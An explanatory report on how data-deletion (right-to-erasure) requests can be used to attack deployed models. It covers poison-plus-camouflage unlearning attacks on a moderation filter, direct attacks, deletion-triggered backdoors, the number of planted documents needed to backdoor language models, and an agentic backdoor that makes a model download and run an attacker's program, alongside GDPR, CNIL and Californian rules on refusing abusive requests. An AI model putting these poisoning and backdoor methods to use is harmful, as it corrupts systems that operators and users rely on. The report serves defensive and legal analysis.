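# Attacks on deployed AI models through data-deletion requests, and the defences against them

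## How a deletion request changes a deployed model

In a deletion request, a person asks an organisation to delete the data it holds about them. If the data helped to train a machine-learning model, the operator (the organisation that trains or runs the model and has to answer the request) may also have to change the model, for instance by retraining it without those data. Many requests rest on the right to erasure, or right to be forgotten, in Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). An attacker can exploit this process by requesting the deletion of data, usually planted earlier, so that the resulting update damages the model, makes it more expensive to run or reveals something about other people's data.

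*Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a social media platform that uses an image classifier to sort posts into "safe" and "unsafe". An attacker wants to get a sexually inappropriate picture of a politician past the filter just before an election. Well ahead of time, the attacker contributes ordinary-looking pictures to the platform's training data. Some are poison, which make the model more likely to label the target image "safe". The others are camouflage, which counteract the poison while they remain in the data, so the filter still blocks the image. Shortly before the election, the attacker asks the platform to delete the camouflage pictures. The platform uses the most thorough method of deletion, training a new filter on all the remaining data, and the new filter lets the image through.

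The platform honoured a valid request without making a technical mistake. This example is hypothetical, but Di and colleagues ran the same sequence of steps on research datasets of labelled photographs.

### How training data shape a model

An image filter of this kind is typically a neural network, a mathematical function controlled by many adjustable numbers called weights. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) describes how training sets these weights, which start at random values. The training program runs the model on a few training examples and computes the loss, a number that grows as the model's answers move away from the correct labels. It then computes the gradient (how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight) and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The program repeats this over many passes through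 the data.

Each training step starts from the weights that all the earlier steps produced. A photograph in the first batch therefore has some effect on every later update, and nobody can afterwards identify which weights belong to it. The program also shuffles the examples randomly for each run, so two runs on identical data generally end with different weights.

Deleting a database record leaves the model unchanged, because the classifier uses only its weights to process a new image and doesn't look anything up in the database. *Hard to Forget* (Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, 2022) treats erasing the raw record as straightforward and removing its influence on the model as the actual problem. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) finds no clean way to locate and delete a single training example inside a model's parameters. In *Respect and facilitate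 the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2024), the French data-protection authority, CNIL, likewise describes each record's contribution as diffuse, at least in complex models such as neural networks.

Some examples matter far more than others. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, set out a standard measure of this, the memorization score. It compares models trained on the whole dataset with models trained on the dataset minus one example, and asks how often each group gives that example its assigned label:

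memorization score = P(correct on example i, trained with i) − P(correct on example i, trained without i)

The score is usually near zero for an ordinary photograph of a cat, because the model learns the same thing from the other cat photographs. It is high for a photograph of a cat that someone has labelled "chair", because a model would give that answer only if it had trained on that photograph. Doing the same subtraction with the models' answers on another example j, instead of on i, gives the cross-influence of i on j. The moderation attack relies on cross-influence, because the attacker deletes some pictures to get a different one through moderation.

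### Full retraining and unlearning

Let D be the training dataset. The forget set F contains the examples covered by a deletion request, and the retain set R = D ∖ F contains the rest. If A is the training procedure, the deployed model is A(D).

Full retraining discards that model and trains a new one, A(R), from scratch on the retain set, so the examples in F cannot have influenced its weights. Much of the literature calls this the "gold standard". Bogen and colleagues keep the term in quotation marks because a retrained model can still produce output that resembles the deleted material. For example, an image generator that never trained on a copyrighted picture of Spiderman may be able to draw something close to it from what it learned from the rest of its training data.

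Retraining without the deleted data is often too expensive for today's largest models. Unlearning is any procedure, U, that starts from the existing model and removes the effect of the forget set. *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026) traces the idea to Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang, who aimed to match a model trained without the deleted data.

Since training involves chance, it makes no sense to demand that the updated model have the same weights as a retrained one. The definitions compare probabilities instead. In exact unlearning, every possible result is as likely as it would be after full retraining. *Towards a Real-World Aligned Benchmark for Unlearning in Recommender Systems* (2025) writes the condition as follows, for every set T of possible models:

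P(U(A(D), R, F) ∈ T) = P(A(R) ∈ T)

Approximate unlearning settles for coming close. In the most common formal version, two small numbers ε and δ limit the gap:

P(U(A(D), R, F) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε · P(A(R) ∈ T) + δ

The same inequality must hold with the two probabilities swapped. With ε = 0.1, for example, no outcome can be more than about 10.5 per cent more likely under one procedure than under the other, apart from the allowance δ. Setting ε and δ to zero gives exact unlearning. The form of the inequality comes from differential privacy, a training guarantee that limits how much any one example can change the distribution of results. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that a model trained with differential privacy still needs deletion, because each example can still have a small influence on it.

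*Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", describes exact unlearning as rarely attainable for large-scale models. Many neural-network methods that need less computation have not been proven to meet even the approximate guarantee. They are designed to approximate the retrained model but may not come close to it.

Neither definition requires the updated model to get the deleted examples wrong. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate this with a toy dataset of shapes from which someone deletes two circles and a star. A retrained model still classifies the deleted circles correctly because plenty of other circles remain, but it fails on the star because few similar examples are left. An operator therefore cannot confirm a deletion by checking that the model now fails on the deleted data.

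### Gradient ascent and sharded training

Gradient ascent reverses the ordinary training step, moving the weights in the direction that raises the loss on the forget set. *Unlearn and Burn* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes it as one of the most popular unlearning algorithms, along with variants that also train on the retain set to protect the model's other abilities. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) compared 100 image classifiers updated this way with 100 retrained ones and found that most settings either barely changed the model or broke it. Part of the problem is that, when the forget set is a random sample of the data, a retrained model does about as well on it as on fresh test images, while gradient ascent pushes the model to do badly on it. The method also has no natural stopping point.

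Sharded training, which Bourtoule and colleagues introduced under the name SISA, prepares a model for later deletions. The operator splits the data into parts called shards, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers, for instance by majority vote. To delete an example, the operator retrains only the model whose shard contained it. Saving intermediate versions of each model shortens the work further, since retraining can resume from the last version saved before the model trained on the deleted example. This counts as exact unlearning because the affected model is retrained without the deleted data.

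The time saved by sharding depends heavily on the task. With 20 shards, Bourtoule and colleagues handled eight requests on a dataset of customer purchases 4.63 times faster than full retraining and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the speedup was only 1.36 times for 39 requests, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points, counting an answer as correct if the right label was among the model's five best guesses. Starting from an already trained network reduced that loss to about two points. They found that sharding no longer saves time once there are about three times as many requests as shards.

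### Poisoning, backdoors and clean labels

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data to make the trained model misbehave. It is older than the research on unlearning. The US standards institute NIST (2025) dates the first known case to 2006, when the target was a system that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. Some poisoning makes the model perform worse overall, while targeted poisoning changes its answer on a few chosen inputs, as in the moderation example.

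A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. In NIST's example, the trigger is a square of white pixels, and the classifier handles ordinary images normally but returns the attacker's label whenever an image contains the square. Unlike targeted poisoning, a backdoor attack requires the attacker to alter both the training data and the input at the time of use.

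Clean-label poisoned examples have labels that look correct to a human inspector. In the experiments of Di and colleagues, the attacker could change each pixel value by at most 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. The altered pictures were nearly indistinguishable from the originals, so inspecting the uploads would probably not have exposed them. The same limit applied to the camouflage points, which are training examples that, until someone deletes them, cancel the effect of the poisoned ones.

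Studies of these attacks usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. This rate means little unless the reader knows what the attacker knew and could access. A white-box attack assumes full access to the model, and a black-box attack assumes only the ability to query it. Many experiments fall between the two. Di and colleagues, for instance, assume that the attacker knows the model's architecture and can compute gradients on a trained copy, which is much more than an ordinary platform user could do.

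### From request to harm

An attack like the one on the image filter depends on a chain of five events:

1. The attacker contributes data.
2. The operator uses those data to train the model.
3. The attacker requests the deletion of some or all of them.
4. The operator updates the model to remove their effect.
5. The operator releases the updated model.

The attack fails if any step fails. If the operator discards the poison pictures before training, the attack stops at step 2. If the operator erases the camouflage pictures from its database but doesn't change the model, the attack stops at step 4, though perhaps only until the next routine retraining. Retraining on the reduced dataset will have the same effect as unlearning the camouflage pictures.

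*Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes attacks that rely on prepared training data from "direct" attacks, which need only a deletion request. Huang and colleagues, for instance, request the deletion of altered images that were never in the training set, and rely on the operator not to check. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) extends the direct approach to large language models. The attacker asks the operator to remove permitted topics that overlap, inside the model, with a topic the attacker wants to damage. The model's knowledge of that topic then deteriorates, although no request named it. Keeping untrusted data out of training does not protect against either attack.

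The published attacks cause four kinds of harm:

- Altered behaviour: the updated model does something specific that the attacker chose, and *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) reports that a deletion can switch on a backdoor even when the deleted examples themselves are unaltered.
- Lost accuracy: the update ruins the model for everyone, as when Huang and colleagues drove a ten-class image classifier down to 3.6 per cent accuracy, well below what random guessing would achieve.
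- Higher cost: Marchant and colleagues design training data whose removal forces a full retraining in a system that would otherwise get by with an update roughly a thousand times faster.
- Leaked data: Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, show that for certain tasks an attacker who controls very few records can reconstruct almost the entire dataset by having them deleted, even if the operator matches full retraining perfectly.

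NIST applies the usual vocabulary of computer security to machine learning. In those terms, altered behaviour violates integrity and leaked data violates privacy. Lost accuracy and higher cost both concern availability, which is whether people can rely on the service when they need it.

Ordinary poisoning can cause several of these harms without any deletion request, but it normally takes effect as soon as the operator trains and deploys the model, on a date over which the attacker has little control. With a deletion request, the attacker chooses when the harm begins. Until then the model can pass its tests, because the harmful behaviour is not yet present. In the moderation example, the harmful image can start to circulate days before the vote, when the platform has little time to notice and respond. An operator that collects requests and retrains at set intervals, as CNIL allows, removes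 some of this control, because the attacker can then target a particular release but not set its date.

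## Deciding what must be deleted and which requests may be refused

A deletion request can harm a model only if the operator changes the model in response, and the law does not always require such a change. Under the GDPR, the operator is normally the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how it uses personal data. Before changing the model, it must determine whether the request has a valid ground and whether the duty to delete extends beyond the stored data. It may also have a reason to refuse.

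### The grounds for erasure

Article 17 does not let people delete their data whenever they like. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data-protection authorities, summarises the conditions in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). A person can demand erasure if:

- the operator no longer needs the data for the purpose for which it collected them;
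- the person withdraws consent and the operator has no other legal basis;
- the person successfully objects to the use of the data, or objects to direct marketing;
- the operator used the data unlawfully;
- EU or national law obliges the operator to erase them; or
- an online service collected the data from a child on the basis of consent.

Whether an operator that trains on its users' uploads can refuse a deletion request depends partly on the legal basis it chose. If it relies on consent, a user can withdraw that consent at any time. If it relies on "legitimate interest", which requires no consent, the user must object on grounds specific to their situation. The operator can then continue using the data if it has compelling legitimate reasons, according to CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026). An attacker would probably find it easier to have planted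 data removed from a platform that relies on consent.

Article 17 also has five exceptions, which cover freedom of expression, legal obligations and public tasks, public health, archiving and research, and legal claims. None deals with computer security or bad faith. An operator that suspects an attack therefore has to rely mainly on Article 12(5), a separate provision on "manifestly unfounded or excessive" requests.

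The right covers only personal data, so it may not cover planted examples that show no person. A picture of a cat may be personal data while the operator can link it to the account that uploaded it, but that link may be gone once the operator has stripped out the account details. CNIL accepts that an operator may be unable to identify people in its training set, and doesn't expect it to keep identifying details just to answer future requests. But the requester may then supply more information, such as a username or a copy of an image, and the operator may ask for proof only if it has reasonable doubts that the data belong to that person. This favours a prepared attacker, who will have kept exact copies of the planted files, over an ordinary user, who may not know which of their pictures the operator used.

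### When the duty reaches the model

The right to erasure applies to the training dataset much as it does to any other large collection of personal data. It applies to the trained model only if the model is not anonymous.

The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, sets out the test for anonymity. The likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data, intentionally or not, by querying it. The assessment must consider all the means that the operator or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, so an operator cannot assume that everyone will use the model as intended. The EDPB expects models to be assessed case by case, with evidence such as the measures taken during training and the results of attempts to extract data.

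CNIL considers that large language models trained on public sources generally fail this test, because they can provide information about real people, especially public figures. A small image classifier that returns only "safe" or "unsafe" has a better chance of passing, but its operator would still have to test it. In some systems, the operator can find the data and remove them. A support vector machine, an older type of classifier, stores some of its training examples explicitly in its parameters, and many chatbots look up documents in an attached database.

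The anonymity test measures a privacy risk, which is a poor guide to the risk of an attack. In the moderation example, the camouflage pictures don't need to be recoverable from the filter's weights for the attack to work. The platform could show that its filter is anonymous, delete the pictures only from the dataset and comply with the law, but this would only postpone the attack until the filter is next retrained. Anonymity does take away some of the attacker's control over timing, because it removes the legal duty to update the current model.

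Where the model is not anonymous, the operator must still check whether it holds data about the person making the request. CNIL suggests searching the training data first, if the operator still has them, and then testing whether the model has memorised any of the person's data found there. For generative models, it recommends a standard set of test prompts. A developer can also ask the requester for prompts that appear to reveal the data. The operator needs to interpret the answers carefully, because a model may infer a correct statement about someone from other data, and a chatbot may take one from a web search. If the operator cannot be sure, CNIL recommends telling the person that the model may have memorised their data.

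### Retraining, filters and disproportionate cost

CNIL describes retraining as the most effective remedy, since it removes the data from the model itself. Retraining is possible only if the operator still has the training data, and CNIL doesn't require operators to keep data they no longer need just so they can retrain.

The operator may handle many requests at once by retraining periodically. It must normally respond to each request as soon as possible, and within one month. It can extend this deadline by two months if the complexity and number of requests justify it, for example because of the amount of retraining involved, but it must inform the person who made the request. If the next retraining falls after the deadline, CNIL suggests filtering the model's outputs in the meantime. After retraining, the operator must supply the new version to its users, if necessary under a contract that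 requires them to stop using old ones.

In the moderation attack, an operator with good grounds for the extension has up to three months, which could delay the update until after the election. Batching requests also helps defend against attacks, chiefly those meant to run up the operator's costs.

When retraining is disproportionate, either for the time being or permanently, the operator can filter the model's outputs instead. The operator has to show that the filters work and that users cannot get around them. CNIL prefers general rules that detect and mask personal data over a blacklist of people who have made requests, because a blacklist can help an outsider work out who is on it. Filtering protects privacy less well than retraining because the data stay in the model. However, it also leaves the weights unchanged, so the attacks described so far cannot use a deletion to trigger hidden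 behaviour in them.

Whether an operator must go further than this depends on a balance. On one side CNIL puts the sensitivity of the data and the harm that disclosure could cause. On the other it puts the operator's freedom to conduct its business, including the computing, environmental, staff and financial costs of retraining. It gives two examples:

- A public figure asks the developer of a large language model to erase them from it. The model drew on many public sources and gives users proper information about the person's public functions. Retraining would be very expensive, so the developer may in principle reject the request.
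- A company trained a model for insurers on real claims, and could not make it anonymous without harming its performance. A claimant who had not objected to being in the training data discovers that certain questions bring up details of their financial settlement. The company must in principle offer a way to erase the data from the model.

The two cases differ in more than cost, because the insurance model exposes private financial information while the language model repeats public information about someone's public role. CNIL also warns that, as unlearning methods improve, operators may have to grant requests they can refuse today.

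An operator under attack may find this balance more useful than accusing the requester of abuse. Planted pictures of cats and cars are hardly sensitive, and if retraining is expensive, the operator can decline to do it without proving anything about the requester's motives. But this helps least with small classifiers, which are cheap to retrain, and Di and colleagues demonstrated the camouflage attack on such models. The operator will normally still have to delete the pictures from the dataset, so declining to retrain may only delay the attack.

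### How organisations handle erasure requests

During 2025, 32 data-protection authorities examined how organisations apply the right to erasure. They contacted 7,943 organisations and received 764 responses, 431 of them from the public sector. Most respondents had received no erasure requests in the previous two years, according to the EDPB, and about 70 per cent received fewer than ten a year. Organisations either rarely rejected requests or rejected more than half of them. The authorities that carried out formal investigations found the rejections generally justified.

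The sample is far from representative. Each authority chose which organisations to ask, and in four countries with large mailings, between 0.6 and 14 per cent replied. The sample also covers erasure in general and includes schools, hospitals and local councils as well as technology companies, so it cannot show how often people ask for data to be removed from a trained model.

Its findings on procedure are still relevant. Seventeen authorities reported organisations whose internal procedure for erasure requests was missing, incomplete or outdated. More than a dozen reported trouble with the exceptions, which some organisations applied without looking at the individual case. Some organisations confused closing an account with erasing the data behind it. Others claimed to have anonymised data when they had only masked part of it or replaced names with codes. An organisation that gets very few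 requests would easily notice a sudden burst, but it may have nobody responsible for finding out the reason.

Half of the authorities that responded also had concerns about back-ups. The EDPB accepts that changing a back-up may be inadvisable, but expects the organisation to keep a record of erasure requests and reapply them if it restores its systems. Without this record, a restored dataset could contain data that the current model no longer reflects, and the next training run would produce an untested model.

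The EDPB also suggests that an operator that needs time to assess a request can restrict its use of the data under Article 18 of the GDPR, which means storing the data without otherwise using them. This could help when the operator suspects an attack, since the data remain available for examination.

### Deletion under US law

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 17. The best-known American case on deleting models came from consumer-protection law. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled with Everalbum, a company whose Ever app stored people's photographs. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about its use of face recognition, and that it had promised to delete the photographs of people who deactivated their accounts but had kept them. The order required the company to delete those photographs, the facial data it had derived from users' pictures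 without their express consent, and the face-recognition models and algorithms it had developed using users' photographs or videos.

This goes further than anything CNIL asks of an operator that receives an erasure request, because the company had to delete whole models. But a government agency pursued that remedy in response to deception. An individual cannot trigger such an order by filing a request, so it is of little use to an attacker. European authorities can also order a developer to erase a model it trained unlawfully, if this is proportionate, according to the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024.

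Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, a business must delete personal information it collected from a consumer if that consumer asks. It has 45 days to comply, which it can extend once by another 45. AB 1008, an amendment in force since January 2025, clarified that personal information can exist in abstract digital formats, including AI systems capable of outputting it. The right to deletion can therefore apply to information in a model, but the amendment does not specify whether the business must retrain the model, filter its outputs or do something else.

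California's exceptions help an operator under attack more than those in Article 17 do. A business may keep information that it reasonably needs to help ensure security and integrity, as long as the use is proportionate. An operator might argue that it needs to keep camouflage points while it investigates a suspected attack. The Act also lets a business refuse manifestly unfounded or excessive requests, but the business must prove that they are, as under the GDPR.

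A second law, the Delete Act, lets Californians send a single deletion request to all registered data brokers through a state website. Since August 2026, brokers have had to collect these requests at least every 45 days. The law covers companies that sell information about people they have no direct relationship with, so it would not normally apply to a platform that trains on its own users' uploads.

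### What AI providers promise

The large AI providers' 2025 consumer policies distinguish between stored conversations and existing models. Anthropic is the most explicit. Under the terms it introduced in August 2025, if a user switches off model training, Anthropic stops using both new and stored chats in future training runs. Data already used remain in runs that have started and in models that have been trained. Anthropic also leaves deleted conversations out of future training.

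OpenAI promised to remove deleted ChatGPT conversations from its systems within 30 days, except where it needed them for legal or security reasons or had already separated the data from the account. Its opt-out from training applied to new conversations. OpenAI warned in its privacy policy that it might be unable to correct the model if it made inaccurate statements about a person, but offered to consider removing the information from ChatGPT's output, which resembles CNIL's second-best remedy. If human reviewers had seen a Gemini conversation, Google kept it for up to three years, separately from the user's account, even if the user deleted their activity.

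None of the three promised to retrain a released model because one user had deleted something. This limits what an attacker can achieve through the ordinary delete button. The deletion affects the next model the company trains, and the company chooses when to train it. If the company builds that model by continuing to train the old one, the deleted data may still influence its weights. The policies don't settle what the companies must do for someone who makes a formal request under Article 17, because a company cannot use its own terms to reduce a legal right.

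### When a request counts as abusive

Article 12(5) of the GDPR allows an operator to refuse a manifestly unfounded or excessive request, or to charge a reasonable fee for it. The leading case on bad faith concerns the right of access, which lets people find out what data an organisation holds about them.

In March 2023 a man living in Austria, whom the court papers call TC, signed up for the newsletter of Brillen Rottler, a family-run German optician. Thirteen days later he asked for access to his data. The company refused, citing reports that he routinely signed up for newsletters, requested access and then claimed compensation. He demanded at least 1,000 euros in compensation. A local court in Arnsberg referred the dispute to the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU), which gave its judgment in *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* on 19 March 2026.

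The Court held that even a first request can be excessive, because the GDPR mentions repetition only as an example and, under a general principle, nobody may rely on EU law for abusive or fraudulent ends. To establish abuse, the organisation has to prove an objective element, which is that the request meets the formal conditions but does not achieve the purpose of the rules. It also has to prove a subjective element, which is that the person intended to gain an advantage by artificially creating the conditions for obtaining it.

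The Court held that courts must interpret Article 12(5) narrowly, as an exception, and that the organisation must demonstrate the abusive purpose "unequivocally". Relevant circumstances include whether the person had to provide the data, why they provided it, how long they waited before making the request and how they behaved. Public information about similar requests to other organisations can count, but only if other evidence supports it.

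On 1 July 2026 the Arnsberg court ruled that TC's request had been abusive. *Abusive DSARs after Brillen Rottler and the EDPB's VRT/NOYB decision*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, lists the facts that persuaded the court. TC had given his full name when an email address was enough. He had no plausible interest in a newsletter about discounts at shops in North Rhine-Westphalia, from a company that delivered only within Germany. He never complained to a data-protection authority, and he missed a hearing the court had ordered him to attend. The court also considered the short interval and his record of similar claims.

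In a decision published two weeks later, by contrast, the EDPB found no abuse in a complaint that the privacy group noyb had brought against the broadcaster VRT. Noyb had acted on behalf of one of its own trainees as part of a coordinated project. The EDPB reasoned that planning, automation and professional help did not make the use of a GDPR right abusive, and that nobody had shown that noyb was pursuing its own interests or seeking money.

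### Applying Brillen Rottler to planted data

The judgment is about access, so applying it to someone who supplies data in order to delete them requires inference. Some parts of its reasoning carry over more easily than others.

The text of Article 12(5) that the CJEU quotes covers action taken under Articles 15 to 22, which include the right to erasure. The Court's reasons for finding that a first request can be excessive rest on that provision's wording and on the general ban on abuse, so they should also apply to a first erasure request.

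The objective element is harder to satisfy. The purpose of access is to let people learn how an organisation uses their data and check that this is lawful. The purpose of erasure is to stop an organisation from holding data it should no longer hold. Deleting an attacker's pictures from the dataset does this, so the attacker could argue that the request achieves the purpose of erasure. The operator's best reply is that a person who provides data only to have them removed never had an interest that erasure could protect. Brillen Rottler gives this reply some support, because the Court left room for a finding of abuse even though answering TC's request would also have achieved the purpose of access, by telling him how the company was using his data.

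An attacker who plants camouflage points fits the subjective element well, at least if the facts are known, because the whole plan is to create the conditions for an erasure request artificially. The attacker wants a corrupted model, whereas TC wanted compensation, which the GDPR itself provides. This difference leaves some doubt, but the Court gave the pursuit of such an advantage only as an example of abusive intention. A&O Shearman reads the case law as also covering an aim to cause harm, such as generating costs for the organisation. On that reading, requests that Marchant and colleagues designed to force expensive retraining would be a clear case.

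The operator has to prove what the requester intended, and this is where it is most likely to fail. Nearly everyone who uploads pictures to a platform does so voluntarily, so voluntary uploading is weak evidence of intent. TC waited thirteen days, but an attacker can wait for months. Clean-label pictures look ordinary, and the attacker can spread them over many accounts and make a single unremarkable request from each. Several people who delete their data in the same week may have read the same news story, and after the VRT decision coordination alone will not be enough. Technical analysis might show that removing certain pictures would change the model's answer on one particular image. This would be strong evidence of the deletion's effect, but it would not by itself prove intent, because an innocent user's data could conceivably have a similar effect.

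The CJEU has confirmed that people can claim compensation when an organisation infringes their GDPR rights by refusing a request, including a request for erasure. They must prove actual damage, and they lose the claim if their own conduct was the determining cause of that damage. An attacker would therefore be unlikely to win compensation, but an honest user wrongly accused of attacking might. A refusal must also be on time, give reasons and tell the person that they can complain to an authority or go to court.

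A&O Shearman advises most organisations to comply first and raise abuse later, if the matter reaches a regulator or a court. This advice suits access requests, where complying takes some staff time, but it works badly for deletion requests meant to attack a model, because complying sets off the attack. An operator can reduce the conflict between complying and preventing an attack by handling the dataset and the model separately. It can promptly restrict or delete the stored data and tell the person it has done so, while using the time the law allows to examine what an updated model would do before releasing it.

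### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 12(5) as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, including the GDPR. The proposal would let organisations refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person abuses their rights for purposes other than protecting their data. The Commission's text ties this new ground to access under Article 15, so it would not directly cover an attacker who asks for erasure. The proposal would also lower the standard for treating a request as excessive, so that an organisation would need only reasonable grounds to believe that it was. This second change could matter more because it is not limited to access.

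Reasonable grounds would be much easier to show than the unequivocal proof that the CJEU required. A suspicious pattern of uploads, together with a technical analysis of the deletion's effect, might be enough. The main objection to the proposal is that it would also make it easier to turn away honest people. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights organisations, argues that the changes would weaken a central tool for uncovering unlawful data use, discrimination and profiling. The consumer organisation BEUC, in *Protecting EU data and privacy rights in the Digital Omnibus*, wants legislators to reject the restrictions on access altogether. Workers also use access requests in disputes with employers, as Uber drivers have done. A European Trade Union Institute study, reported by the news site netzpolitik.org in November 2026 under the heading *Digitaler Omnibus*, concluded that the package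 would weaken employees' data-protection rights.

The package would also affect the grounds for erasure. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that the EU's member states want the GDPR to state that developers may rely on legitimate interest to train AI on personal data. Many developers already do so, but the practice has been legally contested. If more of them adopt it, fewer people will be able to have training data erased simply by withdrawing consent, and more will have to object. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that critics call the provision a blanket permission.

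None of this is law yet. The member states agreed their negotiating position in the Council on 21 October 2026. The European Parliament, where the political groups were still far apart in early October, expects to settle its own position in February 2027. The Council, Parliament and Commission will then negotiate, and any part of the text can still change. For now, an operator that wants to refuse a deletion request as abusive has to meet the standard in Brillen Rottler.

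## Judging whether a system is exposed

An operator doesn't have to wait for a suspicious request to find out whether its model is at risk. The five steps of an attack translate into five questions about the system:

1. Can strangers add training data?
2. Do enough of those data survive filtering to affect the model?
3. Can the operator trace them back to the person who requests their deletion?
4. Does a deletion change the model?
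5. How soon does the operator release the changed model?

The step at which an attack is most likely to fail may protect the system only by accident. A company that switches from yearly to nightly retraining to improve its recommendations could lose its main protection without noticing. The first two questions don't apply to direct attacks, which need no planted data.

Liu and colleagues distinguish three roles an attacker can hold: contributing training data, requesting deletions and using the finished model. An attacker who holds more of these roles can mount a stronger attack, and an ordinary account on a social platform often provides all three.

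### How many examples an attacker needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents in a language model's training text matters much more than their percentage. Earlier research had assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the text, which for a large model means an impractical number of documents. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training text. Each planted document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training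 text.

Souly and colleagues planted no camouflage points and processed no deletion requests in these experiments. An attacker who wanted the backdoor to stay hidden until a deletion would also have to plant camouflage points, which the figure of 250 doesn't include.

They also left open whether such a backdoor survives post-training, the later stages in which a developer turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) tested this with a harder behaviour, in which the model responds to the trigger by running a command that downloads and executes the attacker's program. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path and planted documents made up 0.1 per cent of the training text (roughly 500,000 documents), the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of prompts. With 250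 documents, the backdoor had no effect after post-training at any model size tested. With 2,500, tested in a single training run, the finished model ran the command on at most 1.7 per cent of prompts. The number of documents an attacker needs to plant therefore depends heavily on the behaviour they want to produce.

*SilentCall* (2026) found across 161 training runs that the number of poisoned examples also matters more than their percentage in fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. The threshold can be sharp. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a model trained on 100,000 clean examples learned to answer someone called Michael in German when 500 poisoned examples were added, but not when 400 were. Deleting 100 of the 500 and retraining should therefore remove the habit. An attacker wants a deletion to make the behaviour appear, however, and none of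 these studies measured how much camouflage that would take.

### Four kinds of system

The table gives the likely answers for four common kinds of system.

| | Recommender retrained daily | Moderation classifier trained on uploads | Language model trained on web text | Federated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can strangers add data? | Yes, by using the service | Yes, by uploading | Yes, by posting on public pages | Yes in an open app, rarely in a closed group |
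| Do the data survive filtering? | Probably, if the activity looks normal | Depends on how the platform selects images | Rarely | The server cannot inspect them |
| Can the operator trace them? | Yes, to an account | Yes, to an account | Seldom | To a participant, but not to an example |
| Does a deletion change the model? | Only with retraining from scratch or unlearning | Yes, at the next full retraining | Seldom | Depends on the unlearning method |
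| How soon? | Within a day | At the next release | With the next model | After further training |
| Weakest link | Effect of the deletion | Selection of training images | Effect of the deletion | Entry, or effect of the deletion if anyone can join |

A recommender learns from what people click on and watch, and its logs normally link each action to an account. Whether deleting those records changes the model depends on how the operator trains it. *Real World Large Scale Recommendation Systems Reproducibility and Smooth Activations* (2022) distinguishes models retrained from scratch on refreshed data from models trained continuously as new data arrive. Deleted clicks have no effect on the next model retrained from scratch, but their effect stays in the weights of a continuously trained model unless the operator also runs an unlearning procedure.

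An operator that trains daily could be updating yesterday's model or retraining from scratch on a larger dataset. *Methodologies for Improving Modern Industrial Recommender Systems* (2023), for example, describes systems that turn the past 24 hours of activity into training examples at midnight, which could be used either way. *Monolith* (2022) describes a faster system, a recommender that trains on user actions in real time and periodically copies the new weights to the servers that answer users. *TAGR* (2026) reports a similar arrangement in the live-stream advertising system of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform with more than 400 million daily users. An attacker has less reason to use deletions against these faster systems, because fake clicks can already change the model quickly and whenever the attacker chooses. Deletions would mainly help to hide the attacker's preparation.

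The moderation classifier is probably the most exposed of the four. The platform knows which account supplied each picture, and a small classifier takes little compute to retrain. The attacker's main difficulty is getting the right pictures into the training set. A platform that labels only a sample of its uploads may never select the planted pictures, or it may select the poison without enough camouflage, and then the harmful behaviour could show up in testing. The risk is higher if the platform trains on everything it receives, or on every post that users report, since an attacker can report the planted pictures. There is little public information on how platforms select training data, so outsiders cannot easily judge how common these practices are.

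For language models, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment planted on a public web page would reach the training data. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and multiplied three probabilities:

0.034 (the page has comments) × 0.719 (the comment survives text extraction) × 0.055 (the page passes the filters) ≈ 0.0013

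If 0.13 per cent of attempts succeed, getting 250 documents into the dataset would take roughly 190,000 attempts, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting. However, most of the failures were on pages without comments, which an attacker would skip. On pages with comments, about 4 per cent of planted comments survived, so around 6,300 attempts might be enough. But the researchers simulated the comments instead of posting them on live sites, so their estimate leaves out spam filters and human moderators.

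Planting data on the web can also be cheap. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that an attacker could poison 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, a dataset of captioned web images, for about 60 dollars.

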